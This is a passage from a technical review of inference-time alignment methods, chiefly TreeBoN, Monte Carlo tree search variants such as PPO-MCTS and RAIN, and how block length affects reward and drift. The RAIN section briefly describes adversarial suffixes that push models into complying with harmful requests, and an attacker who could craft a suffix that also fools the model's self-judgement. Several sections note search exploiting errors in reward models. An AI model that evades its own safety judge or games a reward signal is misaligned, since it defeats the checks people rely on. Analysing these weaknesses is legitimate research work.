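Each result comes from 100 prompts and three runs. The reported standard error of nearly three points assumes that all 300 comparisons are independent, so it is too small if the runs used the same prompts. A larger test in the 2025 version of *TreeBoN*, on all 805 AlpacaFarm prompts, supports the main result. The Salesforce model gave win rates of 65.7% at 192 tokens and 60.6% at 384.

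GPT-4 received the two responses in random order, so a preference for the first one would not affect the average. No people rated the responses, and the paper reports no correction for length. If the implicit reward led to longer responses than the reward model did, a judge that favours longer responses would have overstated TreeBoN's advantage.

### Eight candidates against 128

TreeBoN also did well with fewer candidates. Qiu and colleagues varied $N$ on AlpacaFarm with the RLHFlow model and a limit of 384 tokens.

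| TreeBoN candidates | Compute relative to best-of-128 | Win rate against best-of-n with the same $n$ | Win rate against best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.3% | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 16 | 12.5% | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| 32 | 25% | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| 64 | 50% | 58.5 | 56.3 |
| 128 | 100% | 62.2 | 62.2 |

The introduction of the 2024 preprint highlights the first row, where TreeBoN wins 55% of comparisons with 6.3% of the compute, but the abstract does not mention it. The standard error is 2.9 points, so this result is compatible with a tie. A tie with a sixteenth of the compute would still be impressive if best-of-128 were much better than best-of-8.

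The table suggests that it was not. TreeBoN with eight candidates did almost as well against best-of-128 as against best-of-8, so taking 16 times as many samples apparently improved the responses little, as judged by GPT-4. Best-of-8 might therefore have come close to best-of-128 too, at 6.3% of the compute. Qiu and colleagues did not report a comparison of the two, which would have shown how much of the saving is due to TreeBoN.

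### Separating the tree from the score

TreeBoN modifies best-of-n by adding a tree and using an implicit reward. Qiu and colleagues tested each change alone on AlpacaFarm to separate their effects. All win rates below are against ordinary best-of-128 with a reward model.

| Search | Score | 192 tokens | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Reward model | 50.5 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
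| Best-of-128 | RLHFlow, plain sum | 64.9 | 51.3 | 43.1 | 39.3 |
| Best-of-128 | RLHFlow, weighted | 58.5 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| Tree | RLHFlow, weighted | 63.6 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 51.3 |
| Best-of-128 | Salesforce, plain sum | 61.6 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 54.9 |
| Best-of-128 | Salesforce, weighted | 60.1 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 54.9 |
| Tree | Salesforce, weighted | 63.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 58.2 |

With an ordinary reward model, the tree barely beat best-of-n, with an average win rate of 51.6% over the four lengths. Changing only the score helped more. Best-of-128 with the weighted implicit reward averaged 55.4% with the RLHFlow model and 57.5% with the Salesforce model. Adding the tree raised these averages to 58.8% and 61.3%. By this measure, the new score accounts for about three fifths to two thirds of the combined gain.

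Qiu and colleagues conclude that TreeBoN needs both parts. The strongest support is at 384 tokens, where the tree adds ten points with the RLHFlow model and nearly six with the Salesforce model. The tree's contribution is less certain at other lengths. With the RLHFlow model, it is under one point at 576 tokens and negative at 768. At 192 tokens, best-of-128 with the plain sum does slightly better than the tree.

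The length limit may explain how an implicit reward could choose better complete responses than a reward model, even though both DPO models learned from that reward model's preferences. At 192 tokens, many of the "complete" responses are probably cut off, and the reward model was trained on finished ones. This would also explain why the plain RLHFlow score lost its advantage when responses could be longer, but not why the Salesforce score kept some of its advantage.

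Wei and colleagues name compute and reward quality as the two main bottlenecks of tree search, and reward quality seems to matter more here. But the result for one reward model does not rule out reward models in general. In *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues use a reward model to guide their tree search, DARWIN. In the AdaSearch experiments of Quamar and colleagues, selecting blocks with an ordinary reward model beat best-of-n at the same budget.

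### Does the weighting matter?

Qiu and colleagues also compared six scores within the tree, using the RLHFlow model on AlpacaFarm with a limit of 384 tokens.

| Score | Win rate against best-of-128 |
|---|---|
| Weighted implicit reward | 62.1 |
| Plain implicit reward | 61.5 |
| Implicit reward divided by length | 59.1 |
| Implicit reward with exponentially decaying weights | 57.0 |
| DPO model's log-probability divided by length | 22.0 |
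| DPO model's log-probability | 21.7 |

TreeBoN concludes that the weighted version suits the tree best, but its lead over the plain sum is half a point, far below the standard error. The weighting looks more useful in best-of-128 with the RLHFlow model, where it prevented the collapse at 576 and 768 tokens.

Dividing by length cannot change the ranking of candidates that are equally long. The 2.4-point gap between the plain and the length-normalised reward must therefore come from responses that ended early, from the final choice if it used the same score, or from chance. Qiu and colleagues warn that the implicit reward can be used to compare only responses of the same length. In theory, the plain sum from an optimal DPO model can also be used to compare responses of different lengths.

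The exponential version multiplies the weight by 0.95 for each successive token, so the first 96 tokens account for more than 99% of the total weight. After the first layer, the search mostly keeps whole groups of candidates that share a good opening. This version still won 57% of comparisons, which suggests that a substantial part of the benefit comes from choosing a good opening.

Using the DPO model's log-probability alone, without subtracting the base model's, was disastrous, with a win rate of about 22%.

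### More layers or more children

The shape of the tree had less effect. These experiments also used the RLHFlow model and AlpacaFarm, with 128 candidates throughout.

| Layers | Children | 192 tokens | 384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 63.0 | 58.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 63.6 | 62.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 68.3 | 58.9 |

More layers gave slightly better results at both lengths, but every difference is small enough to be due to chance. TreeBoN prunes more severely as the number of children increases, keeping 64 candidates at each step with two children and 16 with eight. Severe pruning did best at 192 tokens and worst at 384. The eight-point gap between two and eight children at 192 tokens may be real, but a setting chosen for one length could work poorly at another.

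### Using the DPO model directly

TreeBoN needs a DPO model as large as the base model it guides. A user who has such a model could have it write the response directly. Chunk-level beam search avoids this objection when its tuned models are much smaller than the base model.

Qiu and colleagues partly address this by comparing TreeBoN with beam search on the Salesforce model itself. They gave TreeBoN 64 candidates and beam search a width of 128 because TreeBoN runs two models. TreeBoN won 55.3% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 58.0% at 384. But beam search maximises only probability, so comparing TreeBoN with ordinary samples from the DPO model, or with best-of-n on those samples, would have better tested whether the tree search is worth running.

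### Comparison with speculative rejection and CARDS

To compare TreeBoN with other methods, Qiu and colleagues gave each about the same number of tokens as best-of-16, which uses 3,072 tokens per prompt when responses are limited to 192 tokens and 6,144 when they are limited to 384. They then used GPT-4 to compare each method's responses with those from best-of-16 on AlpacaFarm.

| Method | 192 tokens | 384 tokens |
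|---|---|---|
| Speculative rejection | 49.7 | 48.8 |
| CARDS | 51.0 | 49.7 |
| TreeBoN | 63.2 | 55.2 |

TreeBoN was the only method to beat best-of-16, though its lead at 384 tokens was less than two standard errors. The experiment was a poor test of the other two methods.

Speculative rejection started with 19 responses and stopped 30% of them. Its token count is consistent with a single round of rejection halfway through, whereas Sun and colleagues used repeated rejections with thousands of responses. This experiment could not have shown a large advantage, because even if speculative rejection had always kept the best of its 19 responses, that response would have had a higher reward than the best of 16 only 54% of the time ($19/35$).

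CARDS used settings that Li and colleagues had chosen for a different reward model and for Llama-7B. Those settings include a target reward, and a target that suits one reward model may be far too high or too low for another. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, CARDS slightly outperformed TreeBoN. Each method did better in its own team's test, so neither test shows which is better.

The comparison also gave TreeBoN extra guidance from a DPO model, while speculative rejection and CARDS used the reward model. Since the tree with an ordinary reward model barely beat best-of-128, much of TreeBoN's lead here may come from the DPO model's better scores. Giving all three methods the same implicit reward would have tested the search procedures more directly.

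### School mathematics

On GSM8K, TreeBoN's best result was with the RLHFlow model at a limit of 576 tokens, where it solved 73% of the problems and best-of-n solved 64%. At the other four limits, it gained only zero to three points over best-of-n with the same model. With the Salesforce model, it scored 11 points below best-of-n at 96 tokens and seven below at 192, but seven above at 384.

In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues scored each solution by averaging a process reward model's scores for the individual steps. The two DPO models appear to have written the solutions themselves this time. The table shows the percentage of problems that best-of-n and TreeBoN solved.

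| Model | Candidates | Limit of 192 tokens | Limit of 384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | 32 | 45.7 → 50.3 | 96.3 → 95.3 |
| RLHFlow | 128 | 43.7 → 51.0 | 97.3 → 95.7 |
| Salesforce | 32 | 26.7 → 26.3 | 91.7 → 89.0 |
| Salesforce | 128 | 24.7 → 25.7 | 91.3 → 90.0 |

At 192 tokens, TreeBoN improved the RLHFlow model's score by five to seven points but made almost no difference to the Salesforce model's. At 384 tokens, it did slightly worse than best-of-n in all four comparisons. Qiu and colleagues explain that the models already solve nearly every problem at the longer limit, which leaves little room for improvement.

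Accuracy jumped with the higher limit, which shows that most failures at 192 tokens happened because the solution did not fit. The tree may have helped by keeping openings that reached the answer quickly, but raising the limit helps much more. With the RLHFlow model, best-of-32 with 384 tokens generates at most 12,288 tokens and solved 96% of the problems, while TreeBoN with 128 candidates and 192 tokens generates twice as many and solved 51%.

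*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) also casts doubt on tree search with process reward models. It reports that such searches did not outperform best-of-n, even though they generated considerably more tokens. The base model often produced a correct solution that the process reward model failed to rank first. Greedy searches, which rely most on the score of each step, did significantly worse than best-of-n. Beam search was the most accurate of the tree searches, because it can keep a solution with one low-scoring step that leads to better steps.

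## Monte Carlo tree search with value estimates and self-evaluation

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every opening it has tried, so it can return to one that looks better after later results, whereas TreeBoN and the other pruning methods permanently discard an opening once its score falls behind. MCTS is best known for its use in AlphaGo, the program that beat the strongest human players at Go.

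*To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) gives a reason to use Monte Carlo tree search for text. When a classifier that distinguishes human from machine writing guides the search, every candidate may at some point look machine-written. A strictly left-to-right search can't recover from this because it can't revise its earlier choices.

### The four steps

Each node in the tree is an unfinished response, and the root is the text generated so far. The search runs a number of simulations, each with four steps:

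1. Select. Start at the root and repeatedly move to the most promising child, until reaching a node that the search has not yet explored.
2. Expand. Use the base model to propose continuations of that node, and add them to the tree as its children.
3. Evaluate. Estimate the node's value, either with a value function or by completing the text at random and scoring the result. The random completion, called a rollout, is where the name "Monte Carlo" comes from.
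4. Back up. Update the visit count and average value of every node on the path back to the root.

After the last simulation, the program usually adds the root's most visited child to the response and searches again from there. Visit counts are safer than average values, because a child with a single lucky evaluation can have the highest average. The added text is final, so later searches can change only what comes after it.

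Selection has to balance continuations that have scored well against those it has hardly tried. Most of the methods below use a version of the PUCT rule, which picks the continuation $a$ of text $s$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\; p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after choosing $a$, $p(a \mid s)$ is its probability under the base model, and $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count the visits to $s$ and to $a$. The second term is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant $c$. It grows when the search visits alternatives to $a$ and shrinks when it visits $a$ itself. An older rule, UCT, ignores the base model's probabilities and gives untried children an infinite bonus, so the search must try every child once before revisiting any, which is impractical when the children are all the tokens in a vocabulary.

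### Two simulations on a small tree

The ibuprofen example shows the effect backing up can have. The reward model gave opening A ("Yes, you can take it") a score of 2 and opening B ("That depends on which tablets") a score of 1. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, $c$ is 1, and the search has visited each opening once.

| | A: visits | A: value | A: selection score | B: visits | B: value | B: selection score |
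|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 2.0 | 2.42 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.28 |
| After simulation 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.35 |
| After simulation 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.27 |

The first simulation selects A and follows it to its more probable completion, "as often as you like", which has a reward of −1. Backing up this result lowers A's average to $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$. The second simulation therefore selects B and reaches the completion that names the types of tablet that interact. This completion has a reward of 5, which raises B's average to 3. A third simulation would visit B again and make it the most visited opening.

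A search that kept only one opening at the start would have chosen A and missed the better answer. MCTS found that answer because the reward model scored the completed responses correctly, even though its scores for the openings were wrong.

### PPL-MCTS and the classifier as guide

*PPL-MCTS* (Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak, 2022) guides the search with a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have a required property. In the experiments, small GPT-2 models wrote reviews with a given sentiment and tweets with a given emotion, using 50 simulations per token. The table shows how often a second classifier, trained on separate data, assigned the text to the intended class, with the text's perplexity in brackets (lower is better).

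| Method | English reviews | Tweets | French reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 ordinary samples | 99% (16.5) | 87% (11.7) | 92% (14.3) |
| Best of 10 from a randomised beam search | 97% (3.8) | 67% (3.9) | 88% (3.9) |
| PPL-MCTS | 97% (5.7) | 84% (4.8) | 89% (5.0) |

Best-of-50 hit the target slightly more often than PPL-MCTS, but its text was much worse. Three colleagues of the researchers rated the readability of 50 French reviews per method, giving 4.05 out of 5 to PPL-MCTS and 2.83 to best-of-50.

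The randomised beam search is a stronger baseline. On both sets of reviews, it did about as well as PPL-MCTS, with lower perplexity and only ten candidates, although its outputs were less varied. It did much worse on the tweets, which had to express one of eight emotions in little space. Tree search therefore seems to have been worth the extra computation mainly on the harder task. The raters did not see the beam search's output.

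Chaffin and colleagues used rollouts only for the tweets, because completing long reviews took too much computation. In a separate test on French reviews, rollouts of ten tokens raised accuracy from 89% to 95%, and rollouts of five tokens gave most of that gain. A few tokens of lookahead were also enough in NeuroLogic A\*esque.

### PPO-MCTS and the discarded value network

A classifier trained on complete texts may be inaccurate on unfinished ones. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that PPO already trains a better evaluator alongside the language model, a value network, which is a learned value function for that model. Developers usually discard this network after training, but PPO-MCTS keeps it and uses it to evaluate nodes, with the PPO-trained model as the base model.

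The value of a branch includes the penalty that PPO applies to each token during training. For every token except the last,

$$Q(s,a) = -\beta \log \frac{p(a \mid s)}{p_0(a \mid s)} + \gamma\, \bar{V}(s')$$

where $p_0$ is the model before PPO, $\bar{V}(s')$ is the average value of the text after adding $a$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. A token that PPO made much more probable must therefore lead to a higher reward to be worth choosing. This doesn't measure the drift caused by the search itself, because the formula compares only the two models.

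PPO-MCTS makes two main changes to the textbook algorithm. It replaces rollouts with a value network, and it gives an untried continuation its parent's value as a starting estimate instead of zero. Values in these models can be in the tens, so starting from zero would make an untried continuation look much worse than those already explored. Suppose the search has found one continuation worth 20, and an untried one has a probability of 0.3. With $c = 8$ and 50 visits to the parent, the untried one has a bonus of about 17. If it starts from zero, its total score is below 20, and the search keeps following the first continuation. If it starts from 20, its score is about 37, and the search tries it.

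Liu and colleagues tested the search on four tasks. For sentiment, GPT-2 Large had to continue a negative opening positively, or the reverse. For toxicity, it had to continue prompts that tend to produce offensive text. The third task was to write a helpful fact for a question-answering model. The fourth was dialogue, in which a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered HH-RLHF prompts. The search ran 50 simulations per token for sentiment, 20 for toxicity and dialogue, and 10 for the facts.

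| Task and measure | PPO model alone | Best-of-n, chosen by value network | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 52.4% | 51.5% | 86.7% |
| Negative continuations | 65.3% | 65.6% | 91.1% |
| Highest toxicity in 25 samples | 0.188 | 0.178 | 0.124 |
| Accuracy of the question-answering model | 58.7% | – | 59.1% |
| Average reward in dialogue | 1.72 | – | 1.75 |

Human raters confirmed the effect on sentiment, finding the PPO-MCTS text more positive in 49% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO text more positive in 27%. For negative continuations, the figures were 47% and 29%. But the raters judged the ordinary text more relevant to the prompt, by 44% to 37% for positive continuations and 50% to 30% for negative ones. This contradicts the paper's claim that the search maintains topicality. A continuation that reverses the mood of its prompt may be harder to keep on topic.

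The gains in the last two rows are small. In dialogue, people preferred PPO-MCTS by five percentage points. Liu and colleagues describe how they ran the human evaluations of sentiment and toxicity, but not the one for dialogue. They left the token penalty out of the dialogue search because of how they had trained the model, and warn that this makes errors in the reward easier to exploit.

### Where the PPO-MCTS gain comes from

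Best-of-n appears not to help in the table because the value network selected the final response. PPO doesn't train this network to match the reward of a complete response. When the reward model selected the response instead, best-of-50 produced positive continuations 72.2% of the time. The other variants help separate the causes of the remaining gap.

| Variant, positive continuations | Success | Perplexity |
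|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50, chosen by reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value network reweights each token, no tree | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| MCTS with the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO training for 5 times as long, no search | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO training for 10 times as long, no search | 86.3% | 4.12 |

With the same reward model, tree search scored nine points higher than best-of-50, and using the value network added another six. Part of this advantage comes from proposing different text. If each sample had a 5% chance of being positive, at least one of 50 would be positive 92% of the time, so on many prompts the PPO model must almost never write a positive continuation. PPO-MCTS flattens the model's probabilities when it selects branches, which makes unusual words easier to reach. In a test with ten simulations per token, this raised the success rate from 63%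 to 79%.

The value network also mattered in dialogue. Replacing it with the reward model in the tree search gave an average reward of 1.70, slightly below the PPO model's 1.72 without search.

Running more simulations per token also raised the success rate, from 79.0% with 10 to 82.9% with 20 and 86.7% with 50, though perplexity rose. Each simulation runs both networks, so Liu and colleagues estimate that decoding slows by a factor of up to twice the number of simulations, or up to 100 for sentiment. Reusing the part of the tree below the chosen token reduces this slowdown. They conclude that search works better than longer training, but a model given ten times as much PPO training had about the same success rate. That model's text had higher perplexity, but it needed no search for each request.

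### RAIN and the model as its own judge

PPO-MCTS only works for models whose developers saved the value network. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), short for "rewindable auto-regressive inference", needs no trained scorer because the base model judges its own text.

Each node in RAIN's search tree is a short run of tokens. RAIN selects a path with the PUCT rule, then shows the base model the text so far and asks whether the response is harmful or harmless. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. RAIN asks twice, with the answer labels swapped the second time in case the model favours option A or B, and averages the two scores. A node's value is the average score of all the judged texts whose path includes it. RAIN then returns to the root and starts the next simulation.

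RAIN also applies each judgement to siblings with a similar meaning, counting it as a fraction of a visit, so a bad score for "To rob" lowers the value of "For robbing". If all of a node's children are alike and score badly, RAIN samples another child. It stops searching once the most visited child of the root has a high enough value, so safe passages take little extra time.

Li and colleagues describe the method as entirely self-contained, though it compares meanings using Sentence-BERT, a separate trained model. The comparison is not essential, since removing it raised the attack success rate only from 19% to 22% in a test with adversarial prompts.

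The main test used sensitive questions from the HH-RLHF data, and GPT-4 judged the harmlessness of the responses. One baseline sampled 500 complete responses and had the model select the best one.

| Model | Accuracy of self-evaluation | One sample harmless | Best of 500 harmless | RAIN harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
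| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

With RAIN, LLaMA 30B stayed about as helpful as before, while smaller models became slightly less helpful. RAIN took 4.4 times as long as ordinary generation with LLaMA 30B and 3.8 times as long with LLaMA-2 70B, compared with 500 times for the sampling baseline. In a separate test with LLaMA-2 13B, ten people judged 96.6% of responses harmless with RAIN and 89.5% without it.

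Li and colleagues attribute the poor performance of best-of-500 to the huge number of possible responses. The coarse scores may also contribute. If a response can score only −1, 0 or +1, many of the 500 will tie for first place, and the choice between them is arbitrary. RAIN's scores are finer because it averages many judgements of related texts.

### How much depends on self-evaluation

The two 7B models judged harmfulness barely better than random guessing, and RAIN helped them little. The published rates are all consistent with a test set of 202 prompts. If the set was that size, RAIN gave each 7B model only ten or eleven more harmless responses, an increase that could be due to chance. GPT-neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters did not improve.

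Accuracy is a rough measure of how well a model can evaluate its own responses. LLaMA 30B's ordinary responses were 82% harmless, so a judge that labeled every response harmless would be 82% accurate but useless for search. RAIN raised the harmless rate to 97%, so the model must have identified many of the harmful responses.

A model's ability to evaluate its own output also varies by task. A model may be able to recognise praise even if it can't tell whether an answer is dangerous. When the goal was a positive film review, RAIN raised LLaMA 7B's success rate from 62% to 82%.

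RAIN also reduced the success of adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. With suffixes tailored to each model, the success rate fell from 86% to 72% for Vicuna 7B and from 94% to 19% for Vicuna 33B. Li and colleagues do not claim that RAIN is robust against an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker could look for a suffix that also makes the model judge the harmful answer harmless.

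### Backing up the best result instead of the average

*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same small tuned and untuned models as weak-to-strong search but replaces chunk-level beam search with MCTS. It scores partial responses the same way, but its selection rule adds a larger exploration bonus where the large base model is uncertain.

The main change in W2S-AlignTree is to the backup step, where each node takes the highest value among its children instead of the average. The value of a partial response therefore reflects its best continuation so far. This suits the method because the final answer comes from the complete responses in the tree. On summaries by Llama-3-8B, a separate reward model gave an average score of 2.18 when nodes took the maximum, 1.46 when they took the average, and 1.85 when they took a mixture of the two.

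Taking the maximum also passes on the largest overestimate, which should make over-optimisation more likely. This drawback did not outweigh the benefit here, at least as measured by the separate reward model, but no people rated the outputs.

Ding and colleagues tested instruction following on eight large models and scored the outputs with two reward models. W2S-AlignTree scored highest in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Chunk-level beam search scored highest in the other four, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct under both reward models. The claim that MCTS "consistently outperforms" the baselines is therefore too strong. The abstract also reports a 15.9% improvement on summaries, from 1.89 to 2.19, but a percentage means little on a reward scale with an arbitrary zero.

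### Searching once to create training data

Much of the recent work on MCTS for safety uses it to create training data rather than to answer users, an application that Wei and colleagues also describe in their survey. The developer then runs the search only when creating the data, and the trained model answers at normal speed. Li and colleagues had suggested this as a way to avoid RAIN's delay.

These methods differ in how they combine safety with helpfulness. *VisuoAlign* (2025), which builds data for models that handle images and text, adds weighted scores for safety and task completion. With equal weights, a dangerous answer that scores 0.2 for safety and 1.0 for the task would outscore a refusal that scores 1.0 and 0.1. *STAIR* (2025) prevents this by always giving safe responses a higher reward than unsafe ones.

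The methods also differ in whether they back up safety scores. *STAIR* passes them back to earlier reasoning steps, so a step loses value if it tends to lead to harmful answers. *PRISM* (2025), another method for images and text, backs up only helpfulness and has GPT-4o score each step's safety separately. This avoids lowering a sound step's value because of a later mistake, but the search may miss a step that looks safe and usually leads to harmful answers.

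## How block length affects reward and drift from the base model

Nearly all of these searches have a block length, from one token in DeAL to the whole response in best-of-n, but experiments have given different results on which lengths work best. When Mudgal and colleagues varied the block length on helpful and harmless dialogue, shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because they expected these to lose the efficiency gain over best-of-n.

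Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) also used helpful and harmless dialogue in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, but short blocks did better. On 1,024 prompts, choosing among four candidates every 16 tokens gave a higher reward than best-of-16 with complete responses of up to 256 tokens, while generating a quarter as much text.

### RMOD's worst-case reward

Son and colleagues' method, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), is a form of blockwise controlled decoding for users who have several goals but don't know how to weigh them. It has one value function per goal. For each block, it looks for the next-block distribution $\pi$ that solves

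$$\max_{\pi} \min_{w} \; \lambda \sum_{g} w_g V_g(\pi) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $V_g(\pi)$ is the expected final reward for goal $g$ if $\pi$ picks the next block. The weights $w_g$ are never negative and add up to 1. Because the inner step minimises over the weights, they shift towards whichever goal the response is serving worst. A small $\lambda$ keeps the weights nearly equal, while a large one puts most of the weight on the worst goal. In practice, the program samples $K$ blocks, estimates the weights from them, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value.

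The main measure is the worst-case reward, which is a method's reward on the goal it serves worst. For the prompt "What do you think is the ugliest part of your body?", a search with equal weights produced a response that scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's response scored 1.41 for harmlessness and 1.15 for helpfulness, so its worst-case reward was 1.15, compared with −0.35 for the equal-we ​​ight search.

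### Equal samples or equal drift

The two results are compatible because the experiments hold different things constant. Mudgal and colleagues compare block lengths at equal drift, while Son and colleagues compare them at an equal number of candidates, where shorter blocks allow much more drift.

The bound on KL divergence for blockwise selection grows with the number of selections. A 256-token response has sixteen 16-token blocks. With $K = 4$, each block can add up to 0.64 nats, for a total of up to 10.2 nats. Best-of-16 makes only one selection, which can add at most 1.84 nats. Best-of-n would need about 72,000 complete responses to reach a bound of 10.2 nats.

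The table combines these bounds with the worst-case rewards that Son and colleagues report for RMOD. At a block length of 256, the search chooses among whole responses.

| Block length | Candidates per block | Tokens generated | Drift, at most (nats) | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 512 | 3.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 4 | 1,024 | 10.2 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 16 | 4,096 | 29.4 | 1.27 |
| 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
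| 256 | 8 | 2,048 | 1.2 | 0.74 |
| 256 | 16 | 4,096 | 1.8 | 0.80 |

For the same 1,024 tokens, short blocks reach 0.95 and whole responses reach 0.62. But whole-response selection with eight candidates reaches 0.74, compared with 0.68 for 16-token blocks with two candidates, even though its drift limit is less than half as high. This agrees with the result from controlled decoding. Short blocks gain more reward per sample, but they may drift further from the base model to get it.

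All the drift figures are upper bounds for full-length responses. Son and colleagues give slightly smaller bounds for short blocks, such as 9.4 nats for $K = 4$, because some responses end early. However, they give 3.02 nats for whole-response best-of-16, which corresponds to an average of 1.6 blocks per response. A whole response is exactly one block, so the bound should be 1.84 nats. This correction makes whole-response selection look better.

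Mudgal and colleagues also plot the upper bound on drift, not the measured drift. The bound is least accurate for very short blocks, so some of the apparent disadvantage of these blocks may come from overestimating their drift.

With $K$ fixed, shortening the blocks allows more drift without generating more text. Mudgal and colleagues did this in a second test on response length, varying the block length with $K$ set to 4, 8 or 16. For each $K$, blockwise selection gave a better trade-off than taking the best of $K$ complete responses from a DPO model, and its advantage grew with $K$. But on helpfulness and harmlessness, the two kinds of selection were about equal when applied to a DPO model with $K = 4$.

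### Why short blocks need fewer samples

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* explains why shorter blocks need fewer samples, using a reward that is the average of many independent parts. In a long sequence, good and bad parts mostly cancel out, so nearly every sample has a reward close to the mean. The number of samples needed to find one with a much higher reward grows exponentially with the sequence's length.

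Suppose the reward is the sum of sixteen independent block scores, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of four candidates for a block scores on average 1.03 above the mean, so choosing each block separately raises the total by $16 \times 1.03 \approx 16.5$. Choosing the best of 16 whole responses raises it by only $4 \times 1.77 \approx 7.1$, because the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16} = 4$.

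Blockwise search loses this advantage when the methods are compared at equal drift. Best-of-n with 72,000 samples has the same drift limit of 10.2 nats and raises the total reward by about 17.2, slightly more than blockwise search does. In this ideal case, block length greatly changes the number of samples needed but has little effect on the trade-off between reward and drift.

Real searches fall short of the ideal case, in which two candidates per block raise the total by 9.0, better than best-of-16. In the RMOD results, two candidates per block do worse than best-of-16 (0.68 against 0.80). The most likely reason is that the value function has to score each short block before the response is finished. If its errors determine which block is kept, the search drifts from the base model without gaining any reward. Some blocks may also matter more than others. A selection near the end of a response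 can add as much drift as one at the start, even when little remains to improve.

### Higher reward and better responses

The measured reward overstates the benefit of short blocks if the search exploits errors in the reward model. Son and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4o score responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if its lower score was above the lower score of the base model's response.

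| Method | Win rate according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| RMOD, 16-token blocks, 16 candidates | 59.1% |
| Equal weights, 16-token blocks, 16 candidates | 57.6% |
| Best-of-16, helpfulness reward only | 58.5% |
| Best-of-16, average of both rewards | 57.0% |
| Best-of-16, lower of the two rewards | 52.6% |
| Best-of-16, harmlessness reward only | 51.1% |

RMOD did best, but its lead over best-of-16 with the helpfulness reward is only 0.6 points, well within sampling error for 1,024 prompts. Blockwise selection and best-of-16 also did about the same with equal weights. RMOD's lead is clear only over the two versions of best-of-16 that relied most on the harmlessness reward. Son and colleagues attribute the poor results of those two versions to over-optimisation of that reward model. Best-of-16 had one advantage in this test because it used the reward models directly instead of value functions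 trained to predict their scores.

These win rates suggest that much of the extra drift was unnecessary. A model that Son and colleagues fine-tuned on RMOD's responses won 57.9% of comparisons with a single response per prompt. Its measured drift was 8.5 nats, while the bound on RMOD's drift was 27.7 nats.

In the AdaSearch experiments on HH-RLHF, Quamar and colleagues found that 32-token blocks had a higher win rate than best-of-30 for six of eight models, according to an outside judge. For a 128-token response, choosing among 30 candidates for each of the four blocks allows up to 9.7 nats of drift from the base model, compared with 2.4 for best-of-30. The extra drift seems to have been worthwhile here, at least for harmlessness, the only quality judged.

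Even with a perfect reward model, average reward and win rate can rank methods differently. A method that gains 10 points on half of the prompts and loses 1 point on the rest has an average gain of 4.5 but wins only half of its comparisons. Another that gains half a point on every prompt wins them all. Earlier theoretical analyses used expected reward and found best-of-n suboptimal, but Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, under mild conditions, a properly tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate. Short blocks look best on average reward, which counts every further increase, but they have less room to improve a win rate that is already high.

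### Delay and calls to the scorer

Shorter blocks let a program start showing text sooner, but they require more scoring. With four candidates per block, a 256-token response needs 1,024 scores if each block is one token, 64 if each is 16 tokens, and four if the search compares whole responses.

With 16 candidates, Son and colleagues found that ordinary controlled decoding with 16-token blocks took 3.14 seconds per 100 tokens of the response, while best-of-16 took 1.0 second. RMOD took 3.28 seconds, so calculating the weights added little time. At these speeds, controlled decoding could display its first 16 tokens after half a second but would need eight seconds to finish a 256-token response. Best-of-16 would display nothing until the whole response was ready at 2.6 seconds. Short blocks are therefore a poor choice for a program that has to wait for the complete response.

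### Best lengths in other experiments

The best block length depends on the task as well as the measure. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best, but they tested much longer responses than the other researchers.

| Experiment | Block lengths tested | Measure | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues, dialogue | up to 32 | win rate at equal drift | the longest |
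| Son and colleagues, dialogue | 16, 64, 256 | worst-case win rate according to the reward models | 16 |
| Son and colleagues, UltraFeedback instructions | 4, 8, 16, 32, 128 | gain in worst-case reward | 16 and 32 |
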